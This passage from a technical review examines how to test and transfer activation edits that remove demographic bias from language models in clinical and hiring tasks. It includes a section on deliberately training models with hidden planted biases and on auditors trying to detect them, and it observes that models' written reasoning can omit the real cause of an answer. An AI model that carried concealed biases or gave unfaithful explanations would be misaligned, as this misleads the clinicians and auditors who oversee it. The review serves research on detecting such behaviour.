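The global edit corrects 45 cases where demographics are irrelevant but introduces errors in 175 where they are relevant. The selective edit corrects 30 and introduces errors in 10. Someone who counted only how often the two patients in a pair get different answers would choose the global edit, because fewer pairs would differ. If the model gives both patients the same answer in the remaining relevant cases, the answers differ in 240 pairs after the global edit and 420 after the selective one.

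Which edit is better also depends on what share of a hospital's cases are relevant. The global edit corrects 9% of irrelevant cases and ruins 35% of relevant ones, so it corrects more cases than it ruins if less than about 20% of the cases are relevant. Below about 8%, it also beats the selective edit. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of case separately, so that each hospital can weight the results by its own mix of cases. A hospital may also want to count some errors more heavily, since missing a drug's danger in pregnancy is worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

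The net gain of 20 is uncertain too. If the selective edit fixed 30 cases and broke 10, the standard error is about 6 and the 95% interval is 8 to 32. An edit that fixed 80 cases and broke 60 would have the same net gain, but its interval would be −3 to 43. Fix and break rates are therefore more informative than the net gain alone, as long as researchers also report the counts behind them.

Young and Matthews multiply the standard error by 2.8 to estimate the smallest effect that a study would detect 80% of the time. That effect is a net change of about 18 cases for the first edit and 33 for the second. A much smaller test could easily miss a gain or loss of this size.

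An edit can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for a small group. If an edit made 10 correct answers wrong, and all 10 came from a group of 40 pregnant patients, accuracy in that group would fall by 25 percentage points. Researchers should also test attributes they didn't edit, because reducing one bias can introduce another. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2025) found that reducing gender bias can introduce ethnicity bias.

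### Answers that change on their own

Many models generate text partly at random, so some answers change even for the same patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the same 16 invented cases ten times and comparing six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. Their main model, apparently Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

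For Llama-3.1-8B it was 21.5%, not far below the 25.1% of the same model's answers that changed when Sakib and colleagues swapped the gender word. The tasks and settings differed, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong.

Subtracting the random changes wouldn't give the size of the bias anyway. If the model answers "Yes" with probability $p_A$ for one patient and $p_B$ for the other, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

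$$\text{rate of changed answers} = \text{average rate of random changes} + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

Suppose a model answers yes 50% of the time for one patient and 60% of the time for another. The two patients get different answers 50% of the time, while two runs for the same patient differ 49% of the time on average. The 10-point gap raises the rate of differing answers by only one percentage point, so even a substantial bias can look like random variation.

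This is a particular problem for testing edits. If an edit lowers the two patients' probabilities from 50% and 60% to 10% and 20%, the rate of changed answers falls from 50% to 26%. The edit seems to have removed about half of the bias, but the gap between the probabilities is still 10 percentage points.

It's better to measure the gap directly. With an open model and a yes-or-no question, researchers can calculate each patient's probability of a "Yes" from the logits without sampling answers. If they have only the written answers, they can compare how often only the man gets a "Yes" with how often only the woman does. Random changes should favour each patient about equally often, while a consistent bias favours one of them. Researchers still need to compare the gap with its target in each case, since opposite biases can cancel out across cases.

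Turning off the random choice of words eliminated the disagreements between Llama-3.1-8B's answers when the researchers ran it on their own computer, but the answers of a model they accessed through a company's servers still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons.

Extra runs can't make up for a small number of cases. Even if all six of the pain cases that Young and Matthews wrote had shown an effect in the same direction, the p-value would have been 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for their seven comparisons. They therefore relied mainly on the Q-Pain cases.

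### Test sets from 2024

*CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) was early to separate cases where sex matters from cases where it doesn't. The models it tested are now very old, but the design is still useful. The researchers took 199 hospital notes about White men, changed each patient to a woman, and measured how many of the recorded diagnoses a model found. About 24% of the notes included a sex-specific diagnosis. The researchers expected models to find fewer diagnoses in those notes after the change, and the same number in the others.

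Llama 3 8B roughly fit this pattern. The share of diagnoses it found fell by 1.8 percentage points in the sex-specific notes and 0.9 points in the sex-neutral ones. Llama 3 70B found slightly more diagnoses in both types of notes. The overall effects of changing the patient's sex were not statistically significant.

The sex-specific part of this test has two weaknesses. The researchers changed the stated sex, pronouns and titles but left the medical findings alone, so some notes described a woman with a man's disease. It isn't clear how a model should respond to that. They also counted any drop as correct, so a model could pass by being worse at diagnosing women in general.

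Another part of CLIMB shows more clearly why both kinds of case are necessary. It tested whether models associated 3,116 female-only diagnoses more strongly with women's names and 529 male-only diagnoses more strongly with men's names. Llama 3 8B did so for 80% of the female-only diagnoses but only 3% of the male-only ones, so it mostly associated diagnoses with women's names regardless of the disease. Llama 2 7B did the reverse, with 0% and 99%, and would have looked almost perfect in a test that covered only male-only diagnoses.

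Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) built *DiversityMedQA* by asking GPT-4 to identify medical exam questions whose answers depended on the patient's gender or ethnicity, removing those questions, and varying the demographics in the rest. This makes sense for detecting bias, but the resulting test can't detect whether an edit has made a model lose medical knowledge that depends on demographics. If an edit made a model suggest ovarian torsion for men, its score might not change.

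GPT-4 removed 602 of 1,273 questions for gender and 608 for ethnicity. The ethnicity count is hard to believe, because few exam answers depend on a patient's ethnicity. The team, which included no medical professionals, acknowledges that GPT-4 may also have missed some demographic-specific questions.

### Newer test sets

In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also started with 1,273 questions from the same exam collection, but they removed only 472 in total, including questions that needed an image. This large disagreement between the two automated filters is a good reason to have clinicians label the cases. The questions that both teams discarded could be a starting point for the missing half of the test.

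AMQA, which the team later renamed FairMedQA, contains 4,806 versions of the remaining 801 cases. One model writes a description of the patient that is meant to provoke bias, and another adds it to the case. If GPT-4o mini's answer doesn't change, the first model can rewrite the description up to twice. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy for men and women differed by 16.9 percentage points on this test, compared with 0.5 points on the earlier test by Benkirane and colleagues, which changed only the label.

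The larger gap partly comes from the added text and the repeated attempts to change an answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of sex alone. AMQA is more useful for finding cases where an edit fails than for estimating how much bias is left.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, made a smaller change to far more cases. Across roughly 69,000 items, they varied only the patient's pronoun ("he", "she" or "they") and measured how similar GPT-4.1's written reasoning was between versions. This method can find cases that deserve a closer look, but a similarity score doesn't show whether a change in the reasoning is medically justified.

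Neither these newer sets nor the sex-neutral cases by Tsintsiper and colleagues pair cases where demographics are irrelevant with cases where they matter and clinicians have labelled the justified difference. The difference-awareness benchmarks by Wang and colleagues include both kinds of case but aren't medical. A hospital that wants to test an edit properly will probably have to build part of the test itself.

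### Models with a planted bias

It is hard to tell whether an edit has removed a bias when nobody knows how large the bias was or what caused it. One solution is to train a model to have a known bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice medical questions. They planted three biases and measured how often the model chose the biased answer for patients with and without the relevant attribute:

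| Planted bias | Original model, with and without the attribute | Required after training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis | 4% and 2% | At least 75%, and at most 5% |
| Choosing aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28 | 30% and 23% | At least 60%, and at most 30% |
| Choosing low-intensity drug treatment for Asian patients | 26% and 24% | At least 60%, and at most 30% |

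The second requirement ensures that the model responds to the attribute rather than diagnosing everyone with arthritis. Of 603 trained versions, 163 met both requirements.

These models would be well suited to testing an edit. A successful edit should lower the share of women diagnosed with arthritis from above 75% back to about 4%, without changing the answers for men. The model should also still be able to diagnose arthritis in women who have it. Researchers could check this with cases where the biased answer is medically correct, as it was in half of the synthetic training cases with the attribute.

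The study tested whether an AI auditor could discover the planted bias. The auditor questioned each model and in some runs also saw information about the model's activations. It was most successful at finding the race bias and least successful at finding the age bias. It got worse at finding the age bias when the researchers gave it answers from a model they had steered to be more honest. That steering was meant to reveal the bias, so this result is weak evidence of how well a demographic edit would work.

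Removing a planted bias may be easier than removing a natural one. Planted biases are crude because the model learns to give the same kind of answer whatever the evidence, while ordinary models often exaggerate a true pattern. Brief extra training may also leave the bias in fewer parts of the model than the original training would. The original Llama is a convenient target for the edit, but it may itself be biased. An edit that fails on these models is therefore unlikely to work on a hospital's model, but one that succeeds still needs testing on ordinary models.

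### Predicting side effects before steering

A full clinical test takes a lot of work, so it would help to rule out bad edits beforehand. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which sparse autoencoder latents would cause the most side effects. Duan measured the stability and collateral spread of 300 latents in each of four models. Stability is how consistently a latent pushes the output in the same direction across different texts. Collateral spread is how many other latents change in a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

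There is a simple reason to expect some side effects to be predictable. If $d$ is the latent's direction, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $g_j$ is the direction to which a later latent $j$ is most sensitive, then for a small edit

$$\text{change in latent } j \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot d$$

A latent whose direction overlaps with many others should therefore disturb more of them. Duan used several measurements that don't require steering, including how close each latent's direction is to others, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly it directly affects the next word. Duan combined these measurements into a prediction using a simple statistical model, then tested the prediction on new latents and new texts.

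In Llama-3.1-8B, the latents with the best predictions had 26% less collateral spread than those with the worst, but they weren't significantly more stable. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was only 4%, again with no gain in stability. The Gemma result is discouraging for work on race, because Duan steered the same layer of Gemma-2-2B in which Ahsan and Wallace found their Black latent.

This method could help researchers choose between several latents that seem to represent the same attribute. But Duan used Wikipedia text and added each latent's direction instead of removing it, so it's unclear how well the predictions would hold for ablation in hospital notes. Collateral spread also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, so a latent that affects only one other concept would score well even if that concept were pregnancy.

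### Common errors

Automatically adding demographics to a question can make it incoherent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added six combinations of race and sex to 150 exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers from six models changed. If a question didn't begin with the patient's age, the software made the patient 45, even when the case was about a newborn. It also added "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to a question about interpreting a study's statistics. A model could change its answer because the text is confusing rather than because of race or sex. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the method as a stress test.

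An edit can also harm a model's medical ability while leaving its text fluent, yet researchers sometimes treat fluency as evidence that the ability is intact. Perplexity may hardly change when a model recommends the wrong drug in a well-written sentence. In one set of models with a planted age bias, Wang and colleagues found that chat quality stayed at 98% of the original model's and general knowledge at 93%, but medical accuracy fell to 74%. A different training method kept medical accuracy at 88%. Researchers should test edited models directly on medical questions, preferably ones similar to the model's actual task.

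Choosing an edit's settings on the test cases makes the edit look better than it is. Suppose someone tries 20 useless edits on the 1,000 cases in the invented example, and each one changes 40 results at random. The best of the 20 will typically have a net gain of about 12 cases, but its expected gain on new cases is zero. Choosing the comparison prompt's wording on the test cases makes the prompt look better than it is too, so researchers should choose that wording on the same tuning cases as the edit's settings.

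A model's written reasoning isn't good evidence that an edit has worked. In Ahsan and Wallace's experiments, the explanations never mentioned race, even when a race latent had changed the answer. When Wang and colleagues' auditor could only question the models, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's reasoning mentioned the planted bias, so it tended to miss biases that the reasoning left out. Benkirane and colleagues also found that a model can reach the correct answer through biased reasoning. Reading the explanations can still reveal problems, but to find out whether an edit worked, researchers have to change the patient's demographics and compare the answers.

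## Whether an edit made for one task works on another

Finding and testing an edit takes a lot of work, so a hospital that has done it for one task will want to reuse the edit on others. Two studies from 2025 disagree on whether this works. Both tested models that select applicants, a task in which race should never count, so the justified difference between races was always zero.

### From university admissions to hiring

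In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to accept or reject invented university applicants. Each profile gave a grade average and the number of clubs and recommendation letters. Only the name suggested whether the applicant was White, Black, Latino or Asian. A similar hiring task covered 40 jobs.

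To measure bias, they compared the decisions for the same qualifications under a name from each group:

$$\text{BiasScore} = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the four decisions for profile $i$, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. A profile adds 0 if all four decisions agree, 43 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly. Google's Gemma 2B scored 13.54 in admissions, so between 27% and 31% of profiles got different decisions depending on the name.

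Nguyen and Tan then looked for race in the model's activations with a method called distributed alignment search. It finds a subspace, in this case 500 independent directions within an activation of 2,048 numbers:

1. Take two applicants with different names and qualifications.
2. Put the second applicant's name on the first applicant's profile and record the model's answer.
3. Run both original profiles. At one token and layer, replace the part of the first applicant's activation that lies in the subspace with the second applicant's, and let the run continue.
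4. Adjust the subspace until the answers in steps 2 and 3 match as often as possible.

If $P$ keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, the replacement in step 3 is

$$h' = (h_1 - P h_1) + P h_2$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the two answers match. In admissions, where guessing would be right about half the time, it reached 85% for Gemma at the final token in layer 10 of 18. For Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, it never exceeded 74%.

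Replacing each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over many applicants lowered Gemma's BiasScore in admissions from 13.54 to 5.75 and raised its acceptance rate by 5 percentage points. Prompts against discrimination either raised the score or made Gemma reject nearly everyone.

They then tried Gemma's subspaces in settings other than the ones they came from, editing layer 11:

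| Subspace moved from | To | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | BiasScore with a random subspace removed | Acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | 66% and 70% |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | 13.32 | 55% and 56% |
| Profile in a paragraph | Profile in a list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | 41% and 4% |
| Profile in a list | Profile in a paragraph | 10.94 | 6.44 | 11.99 | 57% and 59% |
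| Race implied by name | Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | 54% and 74% |
| Race stated | Race implied by name | 12.04 | 4.41 | 17.36 | 57% and 69% |

The edit made for admissions also improved results on hiring, but removing a random subspace achieved about 70% of the same improvement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the main edit averaged within its subspace instead of removing it. Averaging within a random subspace would have been a better control.

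When the profile was presented as a list, the BiasScore fell only because Gemma rejected almost everyone, and a model that rejects every applicant gets a perfect score of zero. The list version also changed the university's stated acceptance rate from 1% to 20% and replaced "be very selective" with "consider carefully", so the layout may not have caused the rejections. Transferring the edit in the opposite direction worked reasonably well.

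LLaMA's results were worse. With the admissions edit, it accepted every applicant for every job. But an edit fitted to hiring had also failed, raising the BiasScore from 26.79 to 37.84, so this isn't clear evidence that transferring the edit caused the failure. The published acceptance rates for the transfer from implied to stated race are identical to those from LLaMA's ordinary admissions test, probably because of a copying error.

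### Realistic hiring

Karvonen and Marks knew about these results and deliberately used different data to find their directions than to test them. They found directions for race and gender in 116 invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and tested them on real CVs from IT workers. In their prompts, they named an employer such as Meta or General Motors and described its culture, and in some they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

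These details brought back bias that had been nearly absent in simpler tests. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt instructed the model to avoid bias. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

Applying affine concept editing at every token and layer then brought the gap below 2.5 points in every setting for all four open models, and usually below 1. Although the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways, the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory).

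The edit also changed how many people the models accepted, which was less welcome. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's increase. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart, raising the lower group to match the higher one adds 6 points to the average. Closing a gender gap of the same size as well would bring the total to 12 points, which is less than the observed 13.5, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

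### Why the two studies disagree

It is tempting to conclude that larger models have a more general representation of race. However, the studies differ in too many ways to support that:

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2 and 3 billion weights | 12 to 27 billion weights |
| Data used to find race | One prompt template per setting | 116 scenarios |
| Place of the edit | Final token, one layer | Every token, every layer |
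| Size of the edit | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction each for race and gender |
| How they chose it | By its effect on the decision | By the difference between group averages |
| Racial groups | Four | Two |

Every comparison between the two studies is therefore confounded. Later experiments help a little, because they vary fewer things at once.

Model size alone probably isn't the explanation. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) took a gender direction from sentences about gender stereotypes and a race direction from texts in two English dialects. They then used these directions to steer models with 7 to 8 billion weights on court verdicts, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. In credit scoring, changing the stated gender moved Llama-3.1-8B's predicted rate of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point,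 while steering suggested an effect of about 5 points. When they replaced the stated gender with strongly masculine or feminine names, the gap was 4.3 points. Steering with a direction from unrelated text had therefore predicted a real bias that changing the stated gender missed.

Cyberey and colleagues say that their method generalises where Nguyen and Tan's did not. The two results are compatible, because Cyberey and colleagues measured how much a model depends on race or gender, while Nguyen and Tan tried to remove that dependence. Inserting a signal at one layer is easier than removing every copy of it.

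The breadth of the data may matter more than the size of the model. Cyberey and colleagues extracted a second race direction from a different set of texts, and the two directions never gave opposite results about which group a model treated worse in court cases. In Llama, the two directions changed the conviction rate by 3.2 and 2.7 points. This is some evidence that varied, general text gives a reusable direction, though nobody has compared broad and narrow data in the same model with everything else held fixed.

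In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) seem to provide a counterexample, because their steering directions came from narrow data and still transferred. They used a small transformer that makes predictions from tables, not a language model. The tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In all four transfers between tasks, steering reduced the average effect of race on the predicted probability, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell significantly, by 2.0 and 4.3 points, only when they applied directions from the infection data to reoffending predictions. Steering failed only once, within a single task, when a direction from the reoffending data increased the effect of race on reoffending predictions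 by 16.5 points.

These results are weaker than they look. Anderson and colleagues added the same direction to both versions of each case, which shouldn't close a gap by itself. Adding almost any direction strongly enough can shrink gaps by driving every probability towards 0% or 100%, and Anderson and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random direction.

Karvonen and Marks removed bias more completely, plausibly because they edited every layer. Nguyen and Tan changed only the final token at one layer, so later layers could still copy information about race from the applicant's name. This could explain why some bias remained, but not why acceptance collapsed.

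The collapse probably has more to do with the size of the edit. A 500-dimensional subspace is about a quarter of the dimensions in Gemma's activation, and removing a random one made the model reject everyone in both of the original tasks. The training pairs had different qualifications, which should have kept grades and other qualifications out of the race subspace, but only for the prompt used in training. In a list, the same 500 dimensions might carry other information the model uses. But lost information can't fully explain the collapse, because averaging the entire activation lowered acceptance in the list setting by only 8 points. Mixing averaged and unaveraged parts may have produced combinations that later layers couldn't handle.

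Nguyen and Tan conclude that models represent race differently in different settings. Their best evidence is that interchange accuracy was also low when they moved the subspaces between settings, in some cases no better than for a random subspace. Still, a subspace selected for its effect on admissions decisions could transfer badly even if the model had a general representation of race. Separating these explanations would require comparing a single direction with a large subspace, and one layer with all layers, in the same model and on the same data.

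### When wide transfer is a problem

The ideal edit for hiring removes the influence of race on every decision, however the employer words the prompt. In a hospital, an edit that broad also affects tasks where the attribute is medically relevant.

A hospital might fit an edit that stops a model from rating men's and women's pain differently, then use the edited model to estimate kidney function. For the 60-year-old patients with a creatinine of 1.0, the correct estimates are about 86 for the man and 64 for the woman. If the edit also removes this difference and the model gives both patients the midpoint, 75, both estimates are wrong by about 11 units. Karvonen and Marks's edit is the riskiest kind to reuse here because it changes every token at every layer.

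A direction can also affect decisions that the researchers weren't studying when they found it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for how expert a model takes its user to be. Steering with it noticeably changed hiring decisions in every model tested.

An edit that fails to remove bias in a new setting may do nothing, or it may damage the answers, as it did when Gemma rejected nearly all the applicants in list format.

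A clinical edit transfers well if it brings the model's difference, $D$, closer to the justified difference, $D^*$, in the new task. The hiring studies can't show whether an edit does this, because $D^*$ was zero throughout. Cyberey and colleagues' medical test can't either, because they discarded exam questions in which the patient's sex could affect the answer. They did check for one kind of side effect in credit scoring. An applicant's credit history explained some of the variation in Llama's answers, and steering gender changed that share by only 0.01. The effects of the other main financial variables were about as stable. A similar check on symptoms and test results would be useful in medicine.

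### Prompts, tasks, hospitals and models

After an edit is made, the prompt can change while the task stays the same, the task itself can change, the notes can come from another hospital, or the hospital can switch to another model. If the edit still works after one of these changes, that is only weak evidence that it will work after the others.

Clinical evidence about prompts is limited. Ahsan and colleagues used the same gender patch with four wordings of their question about depression risk. The gap between women and men averaged 3.5 percentage points, with a spread of 2.2 points between wordings, so the size of the effect depended a lot on the wording. They were measuring bias, so this doesn't show how reliably an edit would remove it.

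Ahsan and colleagues kept the source sentences, layers and strength from their depression test for their diagnosis test, and the patches still affected the answers. This is some evidence that a patch can be reused between clinical tasks, though they tested only one teaching case for each attribute. The "prostate" patch also carried over to sentences about professions. These results show that researchers can control a patient's apparent sex in several settings. Removing bias has transferred less well. Ablating race latents worked on invented patients but hardly at all on real notes.

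Sakib and colleagues have broader clinical evidence, but their method corrects the answer scores. On three further datasets, it fixed more wrong answers than it introduced. One dataset covered whether 288 patients met 13 criteria for joining clinical trials, one covered drug use in hospital notes, and one consisted of questions about published biomedical research. They chose the correction strength separately for each model and dataset, so the results show that the procedure transferred, but not that a fixed correction would.

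Outside medicine, whether an edit transfers between tasks varied with the concept in results from 2026. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested directions for different languages in Qwen2.5-7B. Directions computed from a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another raised the model's score in multilingual maths from 73.6 to 77.0, slightly more than directions computed from the maths task itself.

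Writing style transferred less reliably. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted directions for 36 traits from answers to short general questions, then used them to steer emails and summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, while a few, such as the style of a tweet, became stronger. Some of the apparent loss could come from the scoring, because the new tasks used a different AI judge and scale. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using an edit made for short clinical questions on discharge summaries.

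Researchers still need to test an edit on each new task, because the similarity between two directions doesn't reliably predict whether the edit will work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested directions meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful. In one model, a direction worked on other datasets although it wasn't similar to the directions from those datasets. In another model, the directions were moderately similar but had little effect.

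There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a demographic edit fitted at one hospital works at another. Ahsan and colleagues' depression test used notes from a single medical centre in Boston. An edit for race could easily fail to transfer, because indirect cues such as the patient's language differ between hospitals. An edit for sex might transfer better because notes usually state the patient's sex, but a direction estimated from real notes also reflects the mix of diseases at the hospital they came from.

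An edit made for one model normally won't work on another without changes. Gemma 2B's activations have 2,048 numbers and LLaMA 3.2 3B's have 3,072, and even models with activations of the same length represent information differently. Neuron studies and patching experiments have therefore found different neurons and layers in each model. Researchers can still reuse the method. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used steering to reduce a preference for standard American English in six models, but chose the strength separately for each.

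*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes a more direct way to transfer a direction between models. The method expresses directions from several models in shared coordinates, averages them, and rebuilds the result in a new model using that model's activations on a set of reference inputs, called anchors. It needs no labelled examples of the concept for the new model, so a hospital that switches models might not have to collect new matched notes, though it would still have to test the rebuilt edit.

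### Tests to run before reusing an edit

The two-sided test from the original task is the starting point. Before using the edit anywhere else, a hospital should at least do the following:

1. Change the prompt's wording, layout and answer format, one at a time. Report how often the model says "Yes" overall as well as the gap between groups. For two equally large groups, closing a gap should move the overall rate by no more than half the gap. A larger shift means that the edit is also changing something else.
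2. Test notes that state the attribute and notes that only imply it.
3. Try at least one new task where the attribute shouldn't matter and one where it should, with clinicians' labels for the justified difference.
4. In each new task, compare the reused edit with no edit, a random edit of the same type and size, and an edit fitted to that task. If even the fitted edit fails, as it did for LLaMA in hiring, the problem isn't transfer.
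5. Fit the edit on one hospital's notes and test it on another's, with separate results for each group of patients.
6. After switching to a new model, or updating or fine-tuning the old one, choose the direction, layer and strength again and repeat the tests.

Kidney function is a convenient first test for an edit to the model's representation of a patient's sex, because the 2021 equation gives the correct answer for any age and creatinine level. If the unedited model gives a man and a woman suitably different estimates and the edited model gives them the same one, the hospital should not use the edit for any task where sex matters.
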